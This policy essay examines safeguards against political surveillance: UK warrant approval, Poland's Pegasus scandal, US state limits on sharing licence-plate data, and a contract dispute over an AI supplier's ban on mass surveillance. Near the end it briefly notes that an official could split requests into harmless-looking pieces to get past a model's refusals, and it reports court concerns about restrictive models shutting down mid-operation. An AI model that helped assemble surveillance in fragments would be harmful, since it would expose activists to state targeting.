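The judges also see only what the agency shows them. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years broken the rules on storing and deleting intercepted material, and had kept applying for warrants without telling the judges about the breaches. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found serious failings at MI5 going back to 2014 and criticised the Home Office for ignoring warning signs. The double lock also does not cover searches of number-plate records and face galleries, which are the searches a police officer is most likely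 to run on a protester.

### Poland: courts that approved the spyware

Poland also required a judge's approval, but its government still spied on the opposition. In 2017 the Central Anticorruption Bureau acquired Pegasus, the Israeli company NSO Group's program for taking over a phone and copying its messages, photographs and calls. The Justice Ministry paid 25 million zlotys towards it from a fund meant for victims of crime.

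In late 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phones of several critics of the Polish government. It found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times between April and October 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's parliamentary election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages from his phone during the campaign. Citizen Lab also found traces of the Pegasus spyware on the phones of Roman Giertych, a lawyer for opposition politicians, and Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor who had challenged the government. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of the governing party, admitted in 2022 that Poland had bought Pegasus but denied using it against the opposition.

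The bureau needed the consent of the Prosecutor General and an order from a Warsaw court before it could monitor anyone's communications. A 2016 reform had made the Justice Minister, then Zbigniew Ziobro, the Prosecutor General as well, so the first approval came from a member of the government. Polish courts rarely refused such requests, and judges later said they had not known that the agencies meant to use a tool as powerful as Pegasus. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland* that the country's surveillance law lacked adequate safeguards, including effective judicial control and a way for people to learn afterwards that they had been monitored and to complain.

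The full scale of the surveillance emerged only after the governing party lost power in the October 2023 election. The new Justice Minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them were probably proper targets in criminal cases. Prosecutors began notifying people whose surveillance looked unjustified.

A parliamentary inquiry began in early 2024. That September the Constitutional Tribunal, where the previous majority had chosen most of the judges, declared the inquiry unconstitutional, but the inquiry continued. Ziobro refused to attend until police brought him before it a year later. In November 2025 parliament lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could charge him with offences including misusing the fund that paid for Pegasus. By then he was in Hungary, which granted him asylum in January 2026.

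A judge's approval may still have value, but the Polish case shows how little a judge can do with an uninformative application and no power to check what happens next. Britain's commissioners at least have inspectors who can visit the agency. In Poland, nobody inside the system exposed the hacking. That took researchers abroad with access to the victims' phones, and then a change of government, and not every country can count on either.

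### Data that the leaders don't hold

Federal officials can't search a database that a city refuses to share. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government may not order state and local officers to carry out a federal programme. A state can therefore forbid its police to give licence-plate records to federal agents, as California does. Illinois bans sharing them for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations. Such a law protects against both secret orders and new federal policies, because the president has no authority over the people who keep the data.

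These bans have not always worked. Researchers at the University of Washington reported in October 2025 that Border Patrol had gained access to Washington State's Flock cameras in three ways. Some police departments had chosen to share their data with the agency. Border Patrol could also search the cameras of departments that had not chosen to share. In other cases, local officers ran searches on behalf of federal agents. In August 2025, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had let Customs and Border Protection search Illinois camera data, and the company paused its trials with federal agencies.

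Searches that a local officer runs for a federal agency are the hardest of these to prevent, because the log shows only the local officer and an ordinary reason. A federal agency can also subpoena particular records, and the subpoena overrides a state ban in most cases. Rules that bind the police also don't bind the shops and housing associations that have their own license plate cameras.

A city can cancel its contract, as Evanston, Illinois, did with Flock in August 2025. Flock took its cameras down but then put most of them back without permission, and the city had to order it to remove them again.

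Local control protects people only from distant leaders. A ban on sharing a city's data with Washington does not stop the mayor from finding out who attended a campaign meeting against the mayor's re-election. Deleting the records after three minutes, as New Hampshire does, would keep both the mayor and federal agents from searching them later.

### The dispute over an AI supplier's terms

Private companies build most of the software described here, so a supplier could also refuse to let an agency use it on political targets. The clearest test involves Anthropic, maker of the Claude AI models, and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

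Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

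The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's order that no federal agency use Anthropic's products. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and considered it reasonable to exclude a supplier that had refused to drop its limits. Reuters (2026) reported in *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* that the majority stressed the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

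On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does so again, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

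It is unclear how much the surveillance term would protect anyone. A contract can forbid "mass surveillance of Americans" without settling whether that includes searching for 19,000 donors in messages the government already holds, or analysing location records bought from a data broker. A company may not be able to see what an agency does with its model on a classified network, so it would probably never learn of a secret order. The model might refuse some requests, but an official who wanted a list of activists could ask for it in harmless-looking pieces or use another company's model.

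The term is more useful against an open change of policy, since it doesn't depend on how the government defines a threat. The government must then either respect the limit, persuade the company to drop it or find another supplier. The Anthropic dispute shows that the government may switch suppliers and penalise the company as well. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Whichever side wins, other suppliers will have noticed that they could be penalised for refusing.

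### Whether companies should set the limits

One objection to supplier limits is that they are undemocratic. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but the public has no vote on a company's terms of service. If one supplier may refuse to help with domestic surveillance, another may refuse to help investigate a violent movement that its owner likes. The limits would also differ between contracts and could change whenever a company was sold.

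There is also a practical objection. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the September ruling because it means the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The surveillance term could interfere in this way even where nobody intends to spy on Americans. Intelligence collected from foreigners contains Americans' messages, and an analyst following a terrorist plot can't stop to argue with a supplier about whether summarising those messages counts as mass surveillance.

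These are strong reasons for elected governments to have the last word. They are weaker as a defence of "any lawful use", because that phrase allows whatever the law allows, and American law leaves wide gaps. The government can buy data about Americans that it would need a warrant to demand, and Congress has not voted on whether AI may analyse all of it. The head of one department issued the "any lawful use" instruction. In the hardest case, the official who sets the terms also wants the search, and people who appeal to democratic accountability can't simply assume that this official speaks for the voters.

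Few people would dispute that the department may refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. The two courts disagree about whether the government may also label the company a security risk for insisting on those terms.

Congress could make the surveillance half of the dispute much less contentious by writing the limit into law. Wyden supports a bill that would require a warrant for Americans' communications under Section 702 and stop the government from buying their sensitive data from brokers without court involvement. If it passed, a contract allowing any lawful use would be subject to those limits. They would apply to every supplier, including those with no such terms of their own, and to models that an agency can download and run without anyone's permission.
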